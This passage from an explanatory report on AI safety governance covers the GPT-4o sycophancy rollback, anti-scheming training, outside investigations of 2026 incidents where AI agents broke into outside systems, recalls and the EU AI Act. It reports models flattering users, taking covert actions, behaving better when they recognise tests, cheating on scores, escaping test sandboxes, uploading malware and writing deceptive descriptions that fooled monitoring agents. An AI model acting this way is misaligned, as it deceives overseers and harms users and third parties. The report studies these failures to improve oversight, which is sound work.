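Tests with people are slower than benchmarks, but they need not be very expensive. Bean and colleagues collected their data in eight weeks and paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total. Seven doctors also helped with the scenarios, and the researchers' own time would have cost much more. The results came out in February 2026, 16 months after the last participant finished, but a company preparing a release would not have to wait for a journal. However, even a well-funded study may need months or years to detect harms that develop slowly, such as growing dependence on a chatbot.

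Outside researchers often lack the necessary data because companies hold the records of how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving researchers more access. Voluntary disclosure is unlikely to be enough, since developers told Reuel and colleagues that they gave social impact reporting low priority unless it helped sell the product or meet a legal requirement.

Even with access, researchers cannot easily tell what caused a harm, because people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms may already be more anxious than others or less able to see a doctor. Some users may also be hurt before researchers have an answer.

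Staged release, in which a company gives a product to a small group first, can reduce some of these problems by limiting how many people an unsafe product can harm. If a health service picks at random which clinics get a chatbot first, the remaining clinics also provide a fair comparison. But small pilots often miss rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, there is about a 90 per cent chance that a pilot with 1,000 users will include no such case. Results from one hospital may not apply to another. A pilot can also miss effects that appear only when nearly everyone uses the product, such as crowded emergency departments.

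Monitoring after release covers far more people and can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. The Knight essay cites reports that long conversations can weaken a chatbot's safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some problems, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use. Developers can often reproduce a problem found this way and add it to the tests for their next model. But monitoring comes too late for the first people harmed, and it usually can't establish the cause without an experiment.

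Neither method is acceptable as the main safeguard against a harm that could kill thousands of people at once, because the first case would already be a disaster. For such risks, evaluators have to rely mostly on model tests and controlled trials, though these are imperfect substitutes for real use. For ordinary medical advice, a developer could use model tests to reject bad versions, try the best one with volunteers, and then release it in stages.

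All of these tests depend on someone acting on the results. Kroll and colleagues note that a benchmark or audit result might help a whistleblower, but that its value for safety then depends on how well whistleblowing works in that institution. Weidinger and colleagues want companies to be able to delay a release or suspend a product until they resolve a problem.

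## Fixing models or managing safety in organizations

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, even though unease among some of its own testers gave it reason to delay. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI could have prevented this by changing how it trained the model or how it managed releases.

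### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chat models partly with reward signals for qualities such as correctness and safety. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the update as a whole weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier that week, had said only that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

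The finished model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process didn't include a test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was unlikely to expose the sycophancy, because it measured much the same approval that the new signal had rewarded.

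The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

| Step | What a model fix would change | What better management would change |
|---|---|---|
| Adding users' ratings to the reward | Give the ratings less weight, or penalize flattery | Require staff to check the combined changes against known risks |
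| Testing the finished model | Nothing, unless a test reveals the flaw | Require a sycophancy test |
| Deciding whether to release | Nothing | Let testers' concerns block the release |
| Responding after release | Restore the old version or retrain the new one | Watch for problems and give someone authority to withdraw the update |

A better reward would have prevented the model's sycophancy, but before the release OpenAI had no measurement showing that the reward needed correcting. A rule that let testers block the release would have protected users while leaving the model sycophantic until someone retrained it.

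OpenAI's new rules mostly concerned management. The company said it would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and a flawed personality as reasons to block a launch, even if metrics looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Both accounts of the episode come from OpenAI, which called its explanation of the training an early assessment.

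### Training against known failures

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on a more ambitious model fix. Their 2025 paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Scheming is hard to observe directly, so the researchers counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written principles against such behaviour before it acted. In 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, its rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

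The models often wrote in their reasoning that someone might be testing them. When the researchers altered this reasoning, covert actions became less common if the models were aware of a test and more common if they were not. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models recognizing tests. Suppose the trained model recognized 90 per cent of the tests and took no covert actions in those, but took them in 4 per cent of the rest. Its measured rate would be 0.4 per cent, but its rate in real use, where there is no test to recognize, could be ten times as high.

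Model fixes are also becoming cheaper to find. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to correct ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small models that anyone can download. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The researchers scored a method by how far it moved the model towards a perfect result:

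share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 60 to 90 out of 100 has closed 75 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers used three to five tests for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if a method makes no progress on any one test. They also rejected methods that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

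The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further checks still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and reduced nearly all the failures in simulated conversations designed to provoke them. But when the agents had only one test to improve on, the gains did not carry over to other tests. A developer that uses a single benchmark to correct sycophancy may therefore teach the model little more than how to pass that benchmark.

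The agents' methods beat the best proposals from 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison gave the agents an advantage. Each researcher had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing the results, while the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance, but none of these attempts became a reported result.

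These fixes held on new tests, but Chen and colleagues did not measure behaviour in real use or check whether the gains survived extensive further training on other tasks. Further training matters because, in the GPT-4o episode, a later change weakened a signal that OpenAI already had for restraining sycophancy. The agents also need a test to improve on, and OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test.

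*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns of a different problem in research that people find hard to check. Automated researchers could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving a developer wrongly confident that its model is safe. The study of ten failures mostly avoids this problem because its results could be checked with existing tests.

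Evidence from real incidents is less encouraging. Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of the misbehaviour seen when its models broke into outside systems in 2026. It later simulated the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show what they would do to a real target.

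### Safety management in aviation

Aviation regulators expect airlines to have a safety management system, a planned and documented way of finding and controlling hazards. Australia's regulator has required one from scheduled passenger airlines since 2009. The required system has 15 components grouped under four headings. A confusing airport sign can illustrate these headings.

- **Policy:** managers set safety goals, decide who is accountable and provide the money and staff.
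- **Hazard identification and control:** a pilot reports the sign, and the airline assesses the danger and briefs its crews about it.
- **Assurance:** the airline checks whether crews still take the wrong turning, and audits its own procedures.
- **Promotion:** the airline trains staff and tells them what changed, so that they keep reporting hazards.

In these terms, OpenAI's testers identified a hazard in GPT-4o, but the company had no firm rule for responding to it. Its assurance worked better, because monitoring revealed the problem within two days of the full release.

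Thomas (2012), in *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems*, describes safety management systems as an accumulation of common-sense practices. Regulators did not derive them from a theory of accidents. Companies collected these practices as governments, beginning with Britain's in the 1970s, made companies responsible for managing their own risks instead of only following detailed rules.

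Thomas searched for evidence that safety management systems work and found 2,009 articles, but only 37 met his criteria. Nineteen used objective measures such as injury rates, and most of the 15 that concerned workers' injuries had positive results. In two of them, from manufacturing and the chemical industry, companies with certified systems had significantly fewer accidents. But companies that seek certification may already be more careful than others, and the studies differed on which components helped. The only randomized trial did not measure safety outcomes.

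The evidence on rare, catastrophic accidents is weaker. Only four studies had objective data, and their results were inconsistent. In a European study, scores from a standard audit of safety management predicted neither injuries nor leaks of dangerous substances. An American study found no real relationship between everyday safety and catastrophic events. A British study of offshore oil and gas did link management commitment, which high-reliability theorists also emphasize, to lower accident rates.

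Thomas writes in his summary that safety management systems do "appear to reduce accidents", but concedes in his discussion that research could not adequately answer the question. Part of the difficulty is that major accidents are rare. Suppose each plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident every year, and a management system halves it. Researchers who followed 100 plants with the system and 100 without it for ten years would expect half an accident in the first group and one in the second, so they could easily miss the benefit.

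The review is old, but the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, has since reported similarly that many experts credit the systems with improving safety management, although a lack of suitable statistics makes this hard to demonstrate. AI companies therefore have good reason to borrow from aviation, but they can't assume that the same procedures will prevent rare disasters.

### What AI companies changed in 2026

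OpenAI and Anthropic adopted several such procedures in 2026, many of them after their models broke into outside systems. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity it covers. If the pause rule had applied on 27 June, when staff let the Hugging Face agents' evaluation continue, the default would have been to stop it.

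Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In August it announced software that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test before the action runs, then alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check that their test environments are sealed and that every task has a solution. Testers must tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because only the first sentence still applies if someone has left a connection open by mistake.

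OpenAI also began to introduce safety cases for training, which safety-critical industries already used, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument in which engineers normally have to support each claim with evidence. A safety case for the April 2025 update could have made the lack of any test for sycophancy obvious, but only if someone had thought to include the claim that the update did not make GPT-4o more sycophantic.

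OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend checking training data for tasks that reward cheating, keeping tamper-proof records, and stopping work if a model recognizes tests more often than a set limit. The guidelines don't cover deployment, so a company could follow them and still put a model in an unsuitable product.

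By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. The company had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards. These procedures are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce harm.

### Patches that leave the source in place

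Critics of model fixes argue that correcting one defect doesn't stop a company from producing the next in the same way. Anthropic's training problems support this argument. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training after a version of Claude began writing notes to a nonexistent "reviewer", apparently to earn higher scores. Anthropic also changed the training environments, the tasks and scoring programs that had produced this habit. By spring it was producing new environments faster than staff could check them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using. Fixing one model would have left those environments in use for training others.

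Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating, or could have, to test how much damage such environments could do. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several models already on sale. The experiment is good evidence that a flawed production process can create serious defects. It doesn't show how much harm a few bad environments would do among many sound ones, which is the more usual situation.

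The critics' argument does not apply to every defect. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning that led Mythos 5 to dismiss evidence that its targets were real, and this reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning. More training on good behaviour still reduced it on a separate test. A fix can therefore help even when the defect's cause is unknown, though the developer then has less assurance that the defect will not return.

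### Procedures that become paperwork

The opposite criticism is that managers can follow every procedure while the defects remain. Anthropic had filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. Anthropic's automated monitors also flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

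In a letter, the office of US Rep. Casar objects that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It acknowledges that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished.

An expert witness quoted by openparliament.ca told Canadian legislators that a safety management system works only if a mature safety culture supports it. One sign of such a culture is that safety procedures sometimes stop work that managers want to continue. By that standard, Anthropic's month-long freeze and OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra are signs of a safety culture. Stopping work does not prove that a company is safe, though, because it can stop for the wrong problem.

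Adding procedures can also make existing ones less effective. Thomas warns that companies limit what they spend on safety, so adding activities may leave less time and effort for the critical ones. He found no clear evidence about which components managers could safely drop. Anthropic's human reviewers had a similar problem when the number of flagged environments began to exceed what they could handle. Making fewer flawed environments would have helped them more than adding another procedure.

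### When each remedy needs the other

Better management can replace a model fix when a barrier can keep the model from causing harm. Anthropic believes its models would not have broken into outside systems if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. OpenAI relies heavily on isolation during training, when it is least certain how a model will behave.

Barriers become less useful the more directly a model works with its users. An agent that works on someone's computer needs access to files and programs, so its developer can't simply block that access. With GPT-4o, the harmful output was the reply itself, and OpenAI could not expect a lonely or distressed user to check it. Management could delay the release or withdraw the model, but to be safe, the chatbot still had to flatter people less.

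A model's defects can also weaken the procedures meant to catch them. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on records of the break-ins, those that blocked actions in real time worked reliably. But monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the target as simulated. If a monitor normally catches 90 per cent of attacks on real systems, it would be expected to miss three out of 30. If the reasoning behind the attacks also misleads the monitor, it could miss all 30.

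Model fixes depend on management in turn. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's tests had missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the training and added monitoring before restoring limited use. When it replayed a few of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The replay covered only situations in which the model had already misbehaved, so it doesn't test how the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure. But the researchers would not have known what to correct if OpenAI had not decided to suspend access and study the failures.

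## Product recalls or systemic investigations

OpenAI decided for itself when to suspend its model for long tasks and what to learn from the failures. In American road safety, one public agency handles dangerous products and another studies accidents. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can require a manufacturer to recall a defective vehicle. The NTSB, which investigated the Uber crash in Tempe, examines everything that contributed to an accident but can only recommend changes.

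### What each agency must show

To order a recall, NHTSA must show that a vehicle breaks a federal safety standard or has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. In a 1975 case about wheels that broke on General Motors pickup trucks, a federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures in use can establish a defect, even if nobody has identified the engineering cause. The court also counted failures from misuse that the manufacturer could have foreseen. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, often after NHTSA begins asking questions.

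The NTSB's board votes on the probable cause of an accident after staff have examined the vehicle, the driver, the road and the organizations involved. The agency can subpoena evidence, and it doesn't have to prove that a product was defective or that anyone broke the law. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fear its conclusions.

Companies can ignore recommendations from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). After the 2016 Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to find better ways of checking that drivers were paying attention. In February 2020, the NTSB's chairman said that Tesla was the only one of the six that had not replied.

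A recall can correct a vehicle without changing the management that approved it. The NTSB is more likely to examine the management, but it investigates few road crashes, so it may understand one crash well without knowing how often the same failure occurs. NHTSA is better placed to find that out because it collects complaints and crash reports from across the country.

### The Cruise robotaxi crash

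On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and tried to pull the car over, which is often sensible after a side impact. An update made the cars stay where they were in such cases. Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

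The recall did not deal with what Cruise had told officials. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October and accused it of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. The firm reported in January 2024 that over 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise met officials the day after the crash. Staff had planned to play a video without explaining it, but internet problems interrupted the video in some meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had intended to mislead anyone.

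The recall mainly explained why the car dragged a person, while the law firm's inquiry mainly explained why Cruise was not more open with officials afterwards, on 3 October. Fixing one failure would not have fixed the other. NTSB-style investigators would also have asked why Cruise's safety process had not prepared the car for a person trapped underneath, and whether the state should have required that preparation.

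Cruise chose and paid the law firm, so the firm's conclusions about intent need outside evidence. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, which is hard to reconcile with a simple failure of communication. The prosecutors, unlike the law firm, could bring criminal charges.

### Recalls that may not have worked

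In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles with Autopilot, which controls steering and speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA had investigated for more than two years and thought Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but sent out an update with more warnings and checks. Because the law covers foreseeable misuse, the recall could treat drivers' inattention as a problem with the car. A recall can address some of the human factors that sociotechnical explanations emphasize.

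In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query to check whether Tesla's Autopilot update was an adequate remedy. Updated cars had continued to crash, and drivers could easily reverse part of the update. Those crashes alone don't prove that the update failed, because it could have made crashes rarer without ending them. To find out, NHTSA would need to compare crash rates per mile before and after the update, and allow for any change in where and how people used Autopilot.

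Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, and Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December to correct their software. By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported about 20 violations, some of them after Waymo had updated the cars. The district asked Waymo not to operate while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused, although pausing at those times would have protected the children even if the software was still faulty.

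The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. According to its preliminary findings, in one case that month a car stopped and prompted a remote human assistant to confirm whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. An update that improved bus recognition might have made the question unnecessary, and so might a rule that a car never passes a possible school bus on an assistant's word alone. The NTSB usually takes one to two years to finish an investigation, by which time Waymo may have changed its software many times.

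### European powers over AI

The EU's AI Act gives authorities powers similar to NHTSA's. If an AI system presents a risk and breaks the act's rules, a national authority can order the company to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it, normally within 15 working days. The authority can also demand action on a high-risk system that follows the rules but is still dangerous.

For general-purpose models, these powers belong to the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can request access to its source code. A recall could therefore follow a technical examination by outside experts, though that examination would focus on the model.

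The act also requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, to report serious incidents and investigate them. Providers usually have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 for a death and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it has informed the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. These duties depend on the rules for high-risk systems, which an amendment in July 2026 postponed to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

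Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separately been required to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. Developers who follow it submit a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach and a final report within 60 days of resolving an incident. Ezell and colleagues criticized the third draft of the code for requiring a root cause analysis without saying how to conduct one or what information to use. Under the final version, which is more specific, developers report the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

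A developer that follows this wording will look first at the model and its safeguards. It could cite a rushed release or an ignored warning as the reason a safeguard failed, but the code doesn't expressly mention either. The developer also writes its own analysis and sends it to the EU's AI Office, which doesn't have to publish it.

### Recalling hosted models and downloadable weights

The AI Act counts disabling a system as a recall, so a recall doesn't require returning a product. Most commercial models run on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so the developer can replace a model for every user within hours. By contrast, many car owners never bring in a recalled vehicle for repair.

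The scope of a recall is harder to set for an AI model than for a car. A carmaker can list the vehicles that contain a faulty part, but a flaw that comes from training may also affect the developer's other models, including versions that customers have adapted. Recalling only one version would leave the others in use, while recalling every related model would end many harmless uses. If a fault matters mainly in one setting, such as advice on drug doses, restricting that use may be better than a full recall.

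Replacing a recalled model can also destroy evidence. If the developer deletes the old version, investigators can't rerun the incident to test what caused it. Ezell and colleagues want developers and the companies that deploy agents to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and to give them to investigators on request. A recall order could also require the developer to keep a secure copy of the recalled model.

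Developers mostly can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model. A developer can remove its own copy, ask hosting sites to do the same and publish a safer version. It can't delete or replace copies on other people's computers, and the owners may not want the safer version. When the company Runway removed the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its page on Hugging Face in 2024, other copies remained available. Regulators therefore have to rely more on tests before release and on restricting the products and services that use the weights.

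A recall would also have done little about the break-in at Hugging Face. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released, so there was no product to withdraw. The AI Act largely excludes research and testing before release. An investigation was needed to find out why the agents acted as they did.

### Outside investigators at OpenAI

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents involving AI agents. The researchers would establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also trace causes in training and assess whether the developer's planned remedy addressed those causes.

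According to The Decoder, METR thinks this requires access to the training data and permission to run the models, read complete transcripts and interview staff. A full investigation could take weeks or months. METR suggests that narrower inquiries could give the public basic facts sooner.

The inquiry at OpenAI was the narrower kind. Wijk and colleagues agreed with the company to examine seven questions about the models, their behaviour and the ExploitGym tests. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and the agents' later intrusion into its infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, thinks this intrusion probably matters more than the attack on Hugging Face for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is remedying it, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

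OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, then asked them back twice. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, they received almost 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said they learned about the complex way the agents had organized themselves only on the last day. If OpenAI had limited them to the original two days, the published account would have been wrong or incomplete in important ways.

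OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by those conclusions but acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly out of concern that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. An agency with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing access.

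In November, OpenAI announced four broader outside assessments of its models and safeguards, by the AI research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can interview, and that Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. METR's work will be narrower than METR had proposed. The arrangement gives outsiders more time inside the company, but OpenAI will control much of what they see.

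### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR broader terms for investigating the four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. METR was working on the investigation by early October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

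Even before the inquiry began, preparing for an outsider led Anthropic to check its own records more thoroughly, which a recall procedure might not have done. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident there. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

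In November METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this assessment is separate from the investigation of the break-ins.

### Proposals for a public investigator

In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a federal investigative body. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their argument that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate an incident like the one at Hugging Face. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined that incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

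The new body would be modeled on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It could demand documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would open an investigation only after a clearly defined trigger and limit it to that incident. The law would protect some confidential information and give one agency priority to avoid duplicate investigations.

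Limiting an inquiry to one incident would prevent a general search of a company's files, but it could repeat a weakness of the work at OpenAI, where the same kind of behaviour had appeared in training months before the break-in. An investigator who could not examine that earlier behaviour would miss part of the cause. Congress could avoid this by limiting the inquiry by cause instead of date, so that investigators could examine any earlier event that might help explain the incident.

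Several proposals before Congress resemble one of the two road safety models. According to the Indian Express article, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would provide for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. The shutdown power is closer to a recall. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic representative from Virginia who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, also wants to require companies to report such incidents.

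*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill in September. Senator Josh Hawley had sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack. House Democrats were considering a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they won control of the chamber. Such a committee could obtain documents that METR never saw, but its members would have political reasons to look for someone to blame, and few of them could interpret a training record.

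California has gone further with audits. One new law requires a state agency to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and another requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029. These measures may reveal problems before an incident, but they don't create a body to investigate incidents.

### Cost, expertise, secrecy and delay

Investigating AI agents can be expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models in six days. OpenAI provided the computing free, and they took no payment for the work. Few outside groups could have covered the computing cost themselves. A public body would need its own budget, or the power to make the company provide computing without controlling how investigators use it. Clear criteria for when to investigate would also help, because most incidents, such as a single invented citation,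 do not justify an inquiry on this scale.

The computing was used to run AI agents that read the transcripts, because there was far too much material for three people to read. These analysis agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events. In one case, an attacking agent had written a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project. The first analysis agent didn't make clear that the description was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. Using models from several developers might reduce such errors, although models that share a bias could still agree on a wrong account.

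Skilled people are also scarce. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers even though it has money. In October, Anthropic gave METR researchers access similar to an employee's. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. His objection applies less to an investigation of one incident, where six people can concentrate on a few questions. Still, a federal agency would have to recruit from the same small group of experts, and the companies can pay many of them more.

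Hiring a larger firm can create a conflict of interest. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", an outside assessor that works inside the company, but the two already had a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess.

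Developers also have secrets that investigators could expose. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to develop AI faster.

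That is a reason to limit what investigators publish, but a weaker one for limiting what they can see. Heidy Khlaaf points out that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect. The NTSB can listen to cockpit recordings, but the law forbids it to release the audio. A public body could also decide on redactions itself after hearing the company's objections. In an earlier METR review, which covered part of Anthropic's August risk report, the company could veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. Readers could be more confident of that if Anthropic had had no veto.

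Delay is the hardest objection to answer with more money or staff. A developer can train and release several models in the time the NTSB takes to complete one report, so the findings may describe a system that nobody uses any more. Findings about management and training methods should stay useful longer than findings about a particular model. To protect users in the meantime, regulators can restrict a dangerous model as soon as they have evidence of repeated harm, as NHTSA can with a car, and let investigators work out the causes afterwards. Regulators can change the restriction if investigators find that it addressed the wrong problem.

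## What disciplines and political actors have at stake

An explanation of an AI incident implies who should work on the problem. If a trait of the model caused the harm, the natural experts are machine-learning researchers, many of whom work for developers or need developers' permission to study the models. If the harm came from how organizations used and supervised the technology, social scientists, safety engineers, regulators and the people affected have a stronger claim to influence and funding.

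There is some evidence about whose expertise is given authority. All four groups that OpenAI chose for outside assessments after the Hugging Face break-in specialize in technical AI research. During negotiations over the EU's AI Act, a joint committee of the European Parliament proposed that AI standards should also consider "sociotechnical aspects" and risks to society. *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief by Chen and Metcalf for the research institute Data & Society, reports that the proposal failed and that the final text focuses on technical standards. Engineers are presumably better placed than sociologists to write such standards.

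Neither case shows that the explanation came first. OpenAI may have picked groups that already knew how to study AI agents. The claim about money is mostly inference, because testing it would require counting grants, contracts and jobs before and after a framing became popular.

### Three fields and the dangers they started from

In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) traced how three branches of AI research came to address social questions. One, which they call human-in-the-loop autonomy, studies robots, automated cars and other systems that have to operate among people.

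| Field | Danger it started from | Main methods | Blind spot, according to Andrus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Extinction, if AI escapes its designers' control | Forecasting; game theory, used to match a system's goals to people's | Looks at society mainly when human survival is at stake |
| Fair machine learning | Inequality, when a model's classifications harm some groups | Statistical criteria for equal treatment | Can treat lending and pretrial detention as the same problem |
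| Human-in-the-loop autonomy | Physical accidents | Control theory; predictions of human behaviour | Mostly studies one person with one machine |

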